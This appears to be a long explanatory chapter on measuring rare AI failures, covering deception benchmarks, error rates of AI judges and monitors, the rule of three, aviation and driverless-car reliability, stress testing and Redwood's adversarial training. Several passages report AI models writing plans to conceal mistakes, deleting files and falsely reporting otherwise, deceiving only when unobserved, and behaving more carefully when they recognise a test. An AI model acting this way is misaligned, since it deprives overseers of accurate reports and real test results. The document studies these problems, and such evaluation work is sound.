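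Role-play can also make it unclear whether a model is being dishonest. In one scenario from MASK, a widely used honesty benchmark, the model is a secret agent guarding documents under the White House, and the President asks whether there has been a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that everything was secure, but it wrote the answer like a scene in a novel, with details such as ramrod posture and an unflinching gaze. This would be labelled dishonest under MASK, but the model may have been writing fiction without intending to fool anyone. When Smith and colleagues asked the model to guess the job of the person who wrote such prompts, it very often guessed AI safety researcher, which it rarely guessed for prompts from real users.

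A prompt can change what the model treats as true. The researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and then found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim. If the prompt altered Gemini's belief about its identity, then "I am Qwen" was a mistake, not a lie. A test that labels a statement deceptive because the model said the opposite elsewhere would mislabel this one.

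Some models write out their intention to deceive in their *chain of thought*, the working they produce before an answer. Smith and colleagues accept labels based on such statements as sound for current models. GPT-5.6 Sol's written instructions to conceal mistakes were similarly clear. But under this method, any deception the model doesn't write about is labelled honest. A detector that did well on these labels might have learned only to recognise written statements about deceiving, and so would be no use against a model that deceived without writing them.

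The best reply is to compare what agents say with what they have seen and done. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) first verifies that an agent knows the relevant fact. The agent then negotiates with a customer under a private cost pressure, with no mention of lying. The customer can accept the agent's claim, challenge it or catch the agent lying. The agent then commits to a final action, and a judge labels the round by checking it against the record. *AgentDecept* (2026) also bases its labels on agents' behaviour, and separates falsification, concealment and equivocation. Smith and colleagues themselves are optimistic about studying agents because they consider actions that contradict words the most convincing evidence of deceptive intent.

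This reply is strong enough for many release tests. If the log shows that the assistant deleted the photographs and the assistant reports that it didn't, the developer can label the report a failure without settling what the model intended. The owner needed to know in time to recover the files, and the false report would have done as much harm whether or not the model planned it. Checking what the model knew also rules out simple ignorance, and if the instructions don't mention lying, it is less likely that the model was just following orders.

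The reply doesn't fully answer the argument about detectors. A model might deceive only when it expects not to be caught, and one false report doesn't show whether the model works that way. Researchers would have to vary the circumstances, for example by changing whether the agent expects anyone to read the log, and see whether its reports change too. Even if they do, the model might be playing a role. The reply gives developers a usable label for false reports, but not a trustworthy collection of strategic deceptions for testing a detector.

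### When most flags are false

A judge can misapply even a good rule, and two numbers describe the judge's accuracy. *Sensitivity* is the probability that the judge flags a real failure, and the *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless outputs that it flags.

Suppose one output in 100,000 is a failure, and the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. A million outputs contain 10 failures, of which the judge finds 9. They also contain 999,990 harmless outputs, of which it flags about 1,000. Only 9 of the roughly 1,009 flags are real, or fewer than one in a hundred. The same judge looks excellent when failures are common:

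| Failure rate | Real failures flagged, per million outputs | False flags | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 in 100 | 9,000 | 990 | 90% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 900 | 999 | 47% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |

The judge is still useful in the last row because it cuts a million outputs to about a thousand, which one person could read in 84 hours at five minutes each. A second model could shorten the list further, although both models may well misjudge the same ambiguous cases. Reporting the share of flagged outputs as the failure rate would be a serious error, since it would make the rate look a hundred times higher than it is.

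### Correcting the count

Epidemiologists have the same problem when they use an imperfect test to estimate how many people have a disease. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction in 1978. Let $p$ be the true failure rate, $q$ the share of outputs that the judge flags, $s$ its sensitivity and $f$ its false-positive rate. The flags consist of the failures it catches and the harmless outputs it flags by mistake, so

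$$q = sp + f(1-p)$$

Solving for $p$ gives the Rogan-Gladen estimate:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{q-f}{s-f}$$

In the example, $q$ is 0.001009. Subtracting the false-positive rate of 0.001 leaves 0.000009, and dividing by 0.899 gives 0.00001, the correct rate of one in 100,000.

The correction is exact here because the example uses the expected number of flags. In a real sample, that number would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 32, while only 9 of the flags mark real failures. Another million outputs could easily produce 1,050 flags, for an estimate of 56 failures per million instead of 10, or 970 flags, for an estimate of minus 33. An analyst would replace the negative estimate with zero, which would still be uninformative.

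Uncertainty about the false-positive rate causes even larger errors. Suppose the developer measures it on 10,000 outputs known to be harmless. With a true rate of 0.1%, the judge should flag about ten, but seven or thirteen would be unsurprising. If it flagged seven, the developer would subtract too little and estimate about 340 failures per million, 34 times the truth. If it flagged thirteen, the estimate would be negative. The developer would need about 40 million harmless outputs to reduce the standard error of $f$ to even half the failure rate.

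If 5% of outputs were failures, the same mistake would barely matter, since measuring $f$ as 0.07% instead of 0.1% would change the estimate from 5% to 5.03%. The mistake matters much more when the failure rate falls below the false-positive rate, because most flags are then false and the estimate is a small difference between two much larger numbers.

Real judges can have higher false-positive rates than the one in the example. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) had Claude assess the safety of each conversation right after responding. At a false-positive rate of 1%, Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labelled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. At those rates, a million outputs in the example would produce about 8 correct flags and 10,000 false ones.

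The 78% measures agreement with another model, which isn't quite the same as sensitivity. If the stronger classifier caught only 80% of harmful conversations, and all its flags were right, Claude's true sensitivity could be anywhere from 62% to 82%, depending on how much of the remaining 20% Claude caught. Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed, so the stronger classifier's labels are incomplete.

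A judge's error rates can also change from one set of outputs to another. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras et al., 2025) reported that changing the style of the outputs could raise the share of harmful ones a judge missed by up to 24 percentage points. Business Standard lists other weaknesses that Anthropic warns about, including a preference for longer answers and for models from the judge's own company. A judge may also pass a harmful answer because it contains a warning. The Rogan-Gladen correction assumes that $s$ and $f$ are the same in the new data as in the data used to measure them. A new model with a different writing style could break that assumption even if it is no safer or more dangerous than the old one.

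Judges do worse when the question is less concrete. In August 2026 Anthropic introduced TASTE, which tests how well models assess proposals for AI safety research. The tested model agreed with experienced researchers in 60% of cases. This is weak evidence about how well a model can spot a deleted file, but it's a reason for caution about rules that leave much to the judge's discretion.

For the file assistant, having people read every flag is much better than subtracting an estimated number of false ones. If the reviewers confirm 9 real failures and the judge's sensitivity is 90%, the estimate is 9 divided by 0.9, or 10 per million. Its standard error is about 3 per million, compared with 35 for the Rogan-Gladen estimate, because the reviewers have removed the false flags. Combining a sample of human labels with the model's labels can reduce the reading somewhat.

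The developer still needs to know what share of failures the judge catches, and can measure this only on real failures, which are scarce, or on planted ones. Anthropic had this problem after four incidents in which Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access but was connected to the open internet. The company scanned its transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. The review found all four known incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. This is reassuring, but a review that missed half of all such incidents would still find all four about one time in sixteen. The four also came from evaluations built by the same partner, so an incident in a different setting might have been harder to recognise.

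## How many test cases a rare failure requires

Suppose the file assistant completes 1,000 test tasks without an unauthorised deletion, and the judge has labelled every one correctly. The true failure rate might be zero, but an assistant that fails once in 10,000 tasks would also get a clean result nine times out of ten. The developer can still calculate how high the failure rate could be before 1,000 clean tasks became implausible.

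### The rule of three

Let $p$ be the failure rate and $n$ the number of test tasks. The calculation assumes that the tasks are representative of real use and independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the odds for another. Each task goes well with probability $1-p$, so all of them go well with probability $(1-p)^n$. By convention, statisticians rule out any rate that would give a clean result less than 5% of the time. The highest rate they can't rule out satisfies

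$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking natural logarithms gives $n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is almost exactly $-p$, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Under the *rule of three*, a developer who sees no unauthorised deletions in 1,000 test tasks can be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.3%. If users run a million tasks a day, a rate of 0.3% would mean 3,000 unauthorised deletions a day. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 10 million, the developer needs about 30 million test tasks with no unauthorised deletions.

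One failure during testing raises the multiplier from 3 to about 4.7, and two raise it to 6.3. If the judge catches only 90% of failures and wrongly flags 0.1% of successful tasks, the test needs 33 million tasks instead of 30 million. Someone also has to read about 33,000 false flags, which takes roughly 2,800 hours at five minutes each.

One in 10 million may sound too strict for an assistant that will do a million tasks. At a rate of one in a million, the expected number of failures is exactly one, but the actual number varies. The probability of at least one is

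$$1-(1-10^{-6})^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 1-\frac{1}{e} \approx 63\%$$

There is a 37% chance of no failures and a 26% chance of two or more. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, use the same figures to point out that such a model would produce one harmful output a day on average. That average is correct, but it is the failure rate multiplied by the number of queries, which is close to the chance of at least one failure only when the product is small. For example, a rate of one in 10 million over a million tasks gives a product of 10% and a 9.5% chance of at least one failure.

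A developer who will accept roughly a 10% risk of failure over the first million user tasks therefore needs 30 million test tasks without a failure, or thirty for every user task. Extrapolation and importance sampling can reduce this number, but both require additional assumptions.

### Why paraphrases add so little

A developer with 1,000 prompts could ask a language model to write ten versions of each and claim 10,000 cases. But an assistant that correctly handles "tidy up my downloads" will probably also handle "please clean my downloads folder", so the second result adds little. Let $m$ be the number of versions of each prompt and $\rho$ the correlation between the results for two versions of the same prompt. The number of independent cases that would estimate the failure rate equally well is

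$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho} = \frac{10{,}000}{1+9\times0.5} \approx 1{,}800$$

The denominator is the factor by which correlation inflates the variance of the estimated rate. Putting 1,800 into the rule of three is a reasonable approximation here and gives a ceiling of about 0.17%, far above the 0.03% that 10,000 independent cases would support.

For a rare failure, $\rho$ is roughly the probability that one version of a prompt fails given that another has failed. Suppose the assistant fails on half of the versions of a particular prompt. Five versions would reveal the problem 97% of the time and ten would reveal it 99.9% of the time, so the last five add little. With $\rho$ at about 0.5, 1,000 prompts are equivalent to at most 2,000 independent cases, however many versions of each prompt are tested.

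The correlation between variants of a test case depends on why the failure is rare. It is high when the situation is rare, such as a folder with links in it, because rewording the request doesn't change the folder. It can be close to zero when the situation is common but the model rarely gives the failing response, so ten runs of the same prompt can provide almost as much information as ten separate cases. Paraphrases can also differ more than they appear to. Angell and colleagues found that innocent rewording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

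Even weak correlations matter when the groups are large. If the developer runs 10,000 tasks on 20 simulated computers, 500 on each, a correlation of 0.01 between tasks on the same computer means that the 10,000 tasks provide about as much evidence as 1,670 independent ones. If no task fails, the developer can't measure this correlation from the results. They have to estimate it from a milder failure or an older model, and the estimate may be wrong for the failure in question.

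### Failures once in a billion hours

Safety engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. A common requirement for civil airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why such a strict requirement is reasonable. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

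In the same year, two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, calculated how long testing for a similar requirement would take (*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*). If a system has a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, its average time to failure is about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years. With 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait 114 years on average for the first failure. To distinguish this system reliably from one ten times worse, they would need to see three failures, which would take about 342 years.

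Littlewood and Strigini approached the problem from the point of view of an observer with no prior opinion about a program. After $t_0$ hours without failure, this observer should put the probability of another $t$ clean hours at

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

A thousand failure-free hours therefore give only an even chance of another thousand. Applied to tasks instead of hours, 1,000 failure-free runs of the file assistant would give about a 0.1% chance of a million more. Most developers would find this too pessimistic, since they know something about their system beforehand, but it shows how little evidence the failure-free runs provide by themselves.

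Finding and fixing bugs doesn't solve the problem. Butler and Finelli examined an experiment in which removing six bugs cut one program's failure rate from 98% to 0.08% of inputs. They extrapolated the trend to the failure rate a flight-control system would need and found that testers would have to remove 23 bugs, the last of which would take about 340,000 years to appear. Bugs that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, so the remaining ones take longer to find. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

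A repair can also introduce a new fault, so hours without a failure before the repair are weaker evidence about the program afterwards. This problem is probably worse for a language model, because retraining it to avoid one bad deletion can change its behaviour on many other tasks. The developer should at least rerun the old tests.

AI developers can test faster by running thousands of copies of a model at once. Butler and Finelli thought the cost of fault-tolerant systems would rarely allow testers more than ten. They acknowledged that fast tests could work for a system that receives few inputs. Their flight-control example needs over a million years of testing at ten inputs a second, but at one input a month it would need 16 days if each test took a tenth of a second. Running thirty million short file tasks may therefore be expensive but possible. Thirty billion would be much harder, especially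 because checking an output can take longer than producing it.

This doesn't rule out extremely reliable software. American telephone switches ran complex software and reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year, at least until a large outage in January 1990. But engineers learned how reliable the switches were by operating them for a long time.

### Driverless cars and 275 million miles

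The best-known version of this calculation is in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report on driverless cars by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND. The American road death rate in 2013 was 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to do this.

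That is the most favourable case, because it assumes that nobody dies. Estimating a death rate of this size to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. If driverless cars really were 20% safer than people, an 80% chance of demonstrating it would require 11 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers couldn't prove this kind of safety by test-driving before release, and recommended other methods, including simulation and pilot studies.

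Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles by then. Waymo, the robotaxi company that grew out of Google's project, reported in September 2026 that its cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June. This is almost exactly the RAND minimum, but the cars drove most of those miles carrying passengers, after the company had decided to release them. Ideally, the evidence would have informed that decision.

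The mileage is still too small to establish much about fatal crashes. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would average about 2.9 deaths over 270 million miles, and equally dangerous cars would have none about 5% of the time. Even a record with no deaths would therefore only just meet the usual standard of 95% confidence. One death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles, and two to about 580 million. The national rate also covers motorcycles and freeways, so it isn't the right benchmark for robotaxis on city streets.

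Waymo's safety data combine deaths with serious injuries, and the evidence on that broader measure is much stronger. Over 220.6 million miles up to March 2026, Waymo's cars had about three crashes involving a serious injury or death, 94% fewer than the roughly 50 expected of human drivers on comparable streets. Waymo made this comparison itself, using crash reports that American regulators require. Quartz (2026) adds that the cars travel only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped beforehand.

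A large fall in serious crashes is a good reason to expect fewer deaths, but it doesn't show that deaths have fallen by 94%. The cars might avoid most ordinary collisions and still have a rare fault that is unusually deadly. The software has also changed over those 270 million miles, whereas the RAND calculation assumes the system doesn't change.

### Evidence besides clean tests

These calculations use only clean tests, but developers can draw on other evidence too. Derek Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, reproduces a mailing-list exchange in which Strigini defends the RAND conclusion, provided that accident-free driving is the only evidence. The file assistant's developer also knows how earlier versions behaved, which commands the sandbox blocks and how the assistant did on deliberately difficult cases.

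This reply is correct, but the other evidence is often weaker than it looks. An engineer can load a bridge with twice the expected traffic and infer that it will carry ordinary traffic safely. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software has no comparable scale of stress, because it fails on particular combinations of events. For example, an assistant can pass a very difficult cleanup task and fail an easy one that includes a link.

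A good track record helps only modestly. If a development method has produced $n$ adequate systems in $n$ attempts, and nothing else is known about it, Littlewood and Strigini put the probability that the next will be adequate at $(n+1)/(n+2)$. After ten successes, the next system still has about an 8% chance of being inadequate. Their formula assumes that the new system resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure that.

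Extra safeguards are valuable, but a developer can't multiply their failure rates to estimate how often they will all fail together. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs. Different versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Similarly, a monitor that misses one dangerous deletion in 100 may not make the assistant 100 times safer, because it may miss the same cases the assistant gets wrong.

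### Conservative Bayesian inference

Bayesian statistics can combine this other evidence with test results, starting from a *prior*, the probability that someone assigns to each possible failure rate before testing. But hardly anyone can honestly give a probability for every possible rate. *Conservative Bayesian inference*, which Littlewood and others developed later, needs only part of the prior and fills in the rest in the way least favourable to the claim.

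Suppose the developer wants to claim that the assistant fails at most once in a million tasks. Other evidence makes the developer 90% sure that the rate is no higher than one in 10 million. The least favourable prior puts that 90% at exactly one in 10 million and the other 10% just above one in a million. There the claim is false, but clean tests are as likely as they can be for a system that breaks it. After $n$ clean tasks, the probability that the claim is true is at least

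$$\frac{0.9(1-10^{-7})^n}{0.9(1-10^{-7})^n+0.1(1-10^{-6})^n}$$

After 1,000 clean tasks, the probability that the system meets the claim is 90.01%, so the tests have added almost nothing. After a million, it is 95.7%. Reaching 95% takes about 830,000 clean tasks, compared with 3 million under the rule of three, where 95% instead means that a system failing more often than claimed would have at most a 5% chance of completing every task without a failure. If the developer had been only 50% sure at the start, reaching 95% would take about 3.3 million clean tasks, so the prior would not reduce the testing needed.

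When the test is small, confidence that failures are rare therefore depends mostly on a strong prior. In an example from Littlewood and Strigini, an observer who wants to believe in a median time to failure of a million hours after only 1,000 hours of testing essentially has to believe it beforehand.

That belief must rest on evidence that other people can check. Long operating records from very similar systems would qualify, as would a permission setting outside the model that prevents permanent deletion. Confidence in the development team wouldn't be enough. The developer also can't count the same 1,000 clean tasks twice, first to justify the prior and then as new evidence.

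Suppose there is a 10% chance that the model behaves more carefully because it recognises the test. More clean results of the same kind can't remove that doubt, since the model would produce them either way. Littlewood and Strigini describe the cautious approach of assuming that the system fails whenever an assumption behind the test is false. The developer's confidence would then stay at or below 90%, even after 30 million clean tasks.

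### How severity sets the target

The acceptable failure rate depends on how much damage a failure does. Expected harm per task is the failure rate $p$ multiplied by the damage $D$. If the developer will tolerate expected harm of at most $H$ per task, then $p$ can't exceed $H/D$, and the rule of three gives

$$n \approx \frac{3D}{H}$$

The number of clean tasks therefore rises in proportion to the damage. The amounts below are invented and assume that the developer will tolerate an average loss of a tenth of a cent per task from each kind of failure:

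| What the assistant destroys | Damage | Highest acceptable rate | Clean tasks needed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A cached thumbnail | $0.01 | 1 in 10 | 30 |
| A working document | $100 | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| A home directory | $5,000 | 1 in 5 million | 15 million |
| A company's main database | $5 million | 1 in 5 billion | 15 billion |

The number of test cases needed depends largely on the worst outcome the assistant could cause. An assistant that can reach only a folder of thumbnails needs very little testing, while the same model with access to a company's database needs more than anyone could run. Expected harm may also be too lenient a standard for deaths or other irreversible losses. A developer might instead limit the chance that such a failure ever happens, and the acceptable failure rate per task would then fall as use grows.

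It's often easier to reduce the damage than to prove a lower failure rate. If an automatic backup cuts the cost of losing a home directory from $5,000 to $50, the test requires 150,000 clean tasks instead of 15 million. Littlewood and Strigini likewise discuss designing a system's surroundings so that nobody has to rely on ultra-reliable software. They cite British nuclear guidelines that barred engineers from assuming safety-critical software failed less than once in 10,000 demands. The backup has to be somewhere the assistant can't reach, or a single bad cleanup could destroy both copies.

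## Producing examples of failures that have seldom or never occurred

If the file assistant wipes a home directory once in five million tasks, a developer who tests it on ordinary tasks will spend nearly the whole budget on tasks where it succeeds. Testing it on tasks where it is likely to fail uses the budget better, but the developer then needs to know what such tasks look like and may have only one example, or none.

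### Where examples come from

Past incidents are a natural starting point because they prove that the failure can happen and contain details that hardly anyone would have invented, such as the 614 Windows links in the folder that Claude Code was clearing. However, developers tend to fix the specific incident without fixing the underlying problem. Chang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Reactively Patching Your Model Every Time*, describe a driving system that had a fatal crash with a parked firetruck in 2023 and a potentially fatal one with a parked school bus in 2025. They infer from the lack of further firetruck crashes that the developer had probably fixed that exact case. This evidence is weak, since cars rarely hit firetrucks anyway.

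Waiting for incidents also gets slower as it goes on. Suppose a system can't handle 1,000 situations, all equally common, and users run into them at random. The developer will have seen half of them after about 700 encounters, but will need about 7,500 to see them all, and the last one alone takes 1,000 on average. If each attempted repair works with probability $p$, Chang and colleagues show that the expected number of encounters needed to fix all $M$ situations is

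$$\frac{M}{p}\left(1+\frac{1}{2}+\dots+\frac{1}{M}\right)$$

With $p$ at 0.5, this comes to about 15,000. They recommend repairing whole groups of related situations. If the 1,000 situations fall into 10 groups, and only one in ten attempts to repair a group succeeds, the expected number drops to about 290. This assumes that somebody can identify the groups, which is the hard part. After the Claude Code incident, a sensible group would be every folder whose contents are stored elsewhere, including network drives and shared cloud folders.

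Experts can invent situations that have not occurred yet. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), a review of the field, describes how aviation engineers take a simulated encounter between two aircraft and change the climb rates, accelerations and miss distance until it is close to the worst case. Such cases are easy to explain to a regulator. But an expert who varies a few things at a time will miss failures that happen only when, say, five ordinary conditions occur together.

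A language model can write thousands of cases in an afternoon. This speed is useful because, as Anthropic points out, evaluations usually take a long time to develop and can become obsolete when they end up in the training data of new models or the models outgrow them. But cases from one model tend to resemble each other, and they may leave the owner's wishes too unclear for anyone to label the result.

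Simulators calculate what happens after each action, so they supply both the test case and its label, and they can test crashes without hurting anyone. But they can only reveal failures involving things their makers thought to include.

*Red-teaming* is a search, by people or models, for inputs that make a system fail. It's the best of these sources for failures that nobody expected, because red-teamers can follow up anything odd they notice. But the examples reflect the red-teamers' habits and incentives, so they can be very unrepresentative of the failures that would occur in ordinary use.

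### Searching by near misses

A red-teamer or an algorithm can search for failures systematically by proposing a case, running the system on it, scoring how close it came to failure, and revising the case to get closer. Suppose the file assistant tidies a cluttered downloads folder without losing anything, but the log shows that it also listed the contents of the parent folder. The tester puts some of the owner's files in the parent folder and gives them names that look temporary. On the next run, the assistant tries to delete one, and the command fails only because the file is open in another program. Both runs pass under a rule that counts lost files, but the second came much closer to failure, so the tester builds the next case on it.

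The search depends heavily on the score. If the score is only pass or fail, a tester who has seen a thousand passes can't tell which cases to develop further. The score also limits which failures the search will find. One that counts endangered files will help find deletions but not false reports about them.

Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, used this kind of loop on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of a possible collision and tells them to climb or descend. They defined a failure as two aircraft coming within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. In their simulator, a search algorithm chose how the pilots flew whenever they weren't following an instruction from the system. It scored each simulated encounter roughly as follows:

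$$\text{score} = RF - d(1-F) + \sum_t \log p(x_t)$$

Here $F$ is 1 if the aircraft had a near-collision and 0 if they didn't, $R$ is a fixed reward, and $d$ is the distance between the aircraft at their closest point. The last term adds up how likely each manoeuvre $x_t$ would be in ordinary flight. The distance guides the search towards a near-collision, and the likelihood term favours manoeuvres that pilots might plausibly make. Without that term, the search could have one pilot swerve into the other aircraft at the last second, causing a failure that no warning system could prevent.

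The algorithm kept a tree of the manoeuvres it had tried and mostly explored the highest-scoring branches, while still trying some neglected ones. Lee and colleagues searched from 100 starting positions, which they drew from a statistical model of American radar data, and found near-collisions from 18 of them. Random sampling found none in the same computing time, so the results don't show how many times faster the search was. Most of the near-collisions had several causes, such as a turn that shortened the time available, a change of altitude just before the warning, and the delay before the pilot responded.

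The searches with three aircraft found near-collisions from 25 of 100 starting positions. In some of these near-collisions, contradictory messages between the aircraft led the system to instruct all three to climb at the same rate, so they kept closing in without gaining vertical separation. The ACAS X developers already knew about this problem, but the result is still encouraging because the search found a real design flaw without any hint from them.

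Lee and colleagues also looked for encounters in which ACAS X failed and its predecessor, TCAS, did not. They searched from 2,700 starting positions and found such encounters from 10. When they searched for encounters in which only TCAS failed, they found them from 22. This suggests that ACAS X was better overall but had some weaknesses, which an average over ordinary encounters could easily have hidden. The aviation standards body RTCA accepted ACAS X in September 2018, partly because of this work.

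The simulator's sensors had no noise, and its pilots obeyed every instruction after a fixed delay of three or five seconds. No search in it could therefore have found a near-collision that depended on a bad radar reading or a pilot who ignored the system. The simulator also left out the early traffic alerts that pilots normally receive, so some of the sudden manoeuvres it produced are even less likely in practice than Lee and colleagues calculated.

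Lee and colleagues couldn't tell whether the 82 two-aircraft searches that found no near-collision had missed one or whether none was possible. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* notes that stress tests in general provide no guarantees because they don't cover every scenario. Researchers have since applied adaptive stress testing to self-driving cars and language models.

### Concentrating on dangerous moments

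Many systems have no obvious equivalent of the distance between two aircraft. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018), Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind instead learned from weaker versions of the same system. One of their systems controlled a simulated humanoid that had to stay on its feet. A typical finished version fell only once in 110,000 attempts, far too rarely to learn from, but versions from earlier in training had fallen often. The researchers trained a neural network on those earlier records to predict which starting positions were dangerous. They then drew many positions at random, ran the finished system from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until it fell.

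With the predictor, finding the humanoid's first fall took an average of 33 attempts in the median case. Finding a simulated racing car's first crash took 5 attempts instead of 1,000. The gains in hours were smaller because the predictor also needed training. The humanoid's first fall came about 61 times sooner, after about an hour instead of three days, and the car's first crash came 27 times sooner.

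The researchers also replayed the starting positions that had caused failures during training, which is how a developer builds a test from past incidents. This often found failures faster than random testing, but it found none in one of the five humanoid systems, even though that system still fell from other positions. Training had taught the system to handle the old cases without removing the weakness. Likewise, a file assistant could pass a test made from every deletion on record and still have the weakness that caused those deletions.

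The predictor works only if weaker versions fail in ways related to the finished version's failures, as Uesato and colleagues acknowledge. This assumption seems reasonable for a humanoid that is gradually learning to balance, but it is less safe for a language model with new tools and permissions, since some of its failures may require abilities that the earlier model didn't have.

*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) applied a related idea to traffic. Nearly all driving is uneventful, so a neural network that learns from all of it gets very little information about crashes. The University of Michigan team therefore discarded the time steps when no crash was likely (99.3% of them in one experiment) and trained the network on the rest. The network then directed the traffic around the car under test. The other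 cars drove normally except at selected moments, when one might do something dangerous such as cutting in.

In this traffic, about one test in 310 ended in a crash, compared with one in 6.3 million when the simulated cars all drove normally. Feng and colleagues knew how likely each dangerous manoeuvre was in both kinds of traffic, so they could weight each crash to estimate the crash rate in normal traffic. They also tested a real car, a Lincoln with open-source driving software, on physical tracks where it reacted to virtual vehicles. The table shows the gains alongside those from 2018. Uesato and colleagues' figures are medians over five systems, so dividing one by another doesn't give exactly the ratio shown.

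| System | Aim | Ordinary tests needed | Targeted tests needed | Speed-up |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Simulated racing car (Uesato and colleagues) | Find one failure | 1,000 | 5 | 198 |
| Simulated humanoid (Uesato and colleagues) | Find one failure | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 |
| Simulated highway driving (Feng and colleagues) | Crash rate to within 30% | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Real car on a highway track (Feng and colleagues) | Crash rate to within 30% | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |

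Estimating a failure rate is generally harder than finding one failure, because the tests have to cover all the ways of failing. When Uesato and colleagues used their predictor to estimate failure rates, it reduced the number of attempts needed by only 14-fold for the car and 34-fold for the humanoid.

All of these speed-ups depend on an accurate simulator, because running it faster doesn't correct its errors. Feng and colleagues built their ordinary traffic from records of real driving and treat the crash rate in it as the car's real crash rate. But of the six layers that researchers use to describe a driving scenario, they mainly modelled moving objects and the shape of the road. Weather and temporary changes such as roadworks belong to other layers, so a car that fails to see lane markings in heavy snow could still do very well. In the track tests, the other vehicles were virtual, so the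 results probably revealed little about how reliably the car's sensors would detect a real truck.

A developer of a file assistant has one advantage, because a simulated computer has a real file system and deleting a file there works as it does on a laptop. The owner is hard to simulate, including what they keep in odd places, how vaguely they phrase requests, and which files they would miss.

### Redwood's attempt to make a text model reliable

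Finding failures is useful only if the developer can act on them. In *adversarial training*, developers search for inputs that make a model fail, train the model on them, and search again. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues) describes a 2022 attempt at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The researchers wanted a system that continued short stories without ever introducing an injury. One language model wrote the next sentence, and a second model, the classifier, rejected any sentence it classified as harmful. The system failed when the classifier accepted a sentence that introduced an injury.

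The classifier estimated how likely each sentence was to contain an injury. Contractors wrote passages containing injuries and revised them until the estimate fell below 5%. Redwood added 1,492 of these to the training data, then 12,514 paraphrases by GPT-3, and finally 4,904 passages that the contractors had written with an editing tool that helped them lower the estimate.

This worked by one measure, the time contractors took to find a failure. With the tool, the average rose from 13 minutes for the original classifier to 26 for the final one. Without the tool, it rose from 20 minutes to 44, though the last figure could plausibly be anywhere from 31 to 67. Each contractor worked on a randomly chosen classifier each day without knowing which, so the comparison with the tool was reasonably fair.

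The researchers also tried the classifiers on 100,033 ordinary passages, of which 2,447 contained injuries. The original classifier missed two of these, and the classifiers from each further round of adversarial training missed two or three. The training had no visible effect on ordinary passages, but even a test of this size was too small to reveal a modest effect. All the classifiers did well mainly because the researchers had set a very strict threshold, at which the classifiers also rejected about a quarter of the harmless passages.

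Redwood Research's *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (September 2022) calls the tone of the organisation's original announcement, made months earlier, "too positive". Redwood had hoped to build a classifier in which nobody could find a failure, and fell well short. After the study came out, one of the researchers spent about 40 minutes with the tool and produced a sentence in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The final classifier gave this sentence a 0.10% probability of describing an injury.

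The contractors' examples had been much milder than this, probably because of their instructions. Redwood had asked them to get the score as low as possible while keeping the passage injurious, so they wrote borderline cases, such as a remark implying that somebody's throat had been cut the day before. Many found a simple tactic and used it repeatedly, and it kept working because Redwood updated the classifier only once while they were using the tool. Redwood suspected that much of the apparent improvement came from the classifier learning to recognise the contractors' style.

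This is good evidence that the time needed to find a failure can double while failures in ordinary use remain about as common as before. The doubling applied to these contractors, with this tool and these instructions, and the classifier still failed when a researcher looked for something worse. The result doesn't show that adversarial training can't work. Redwood Research thought that poor training choices could explain the result, and its small classifiers hadn't learned the adversarial examples properly.

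### Auditing by AI agents

Redwood had to pay people to search for failures because it couldn't get a language model to do it well. Developers now routinely give this work to AI agents. With Anthropic's open-source tool *Petri* (2025), a researcher writes a short instruction describing a situation to explore. An agent then plays it out with the model under test over many turns, with simulated users and tools, and the tool scores and summarises the model's behaviour. Anthropic says that testing one idea takes a researcher only minutes of hands-on work.

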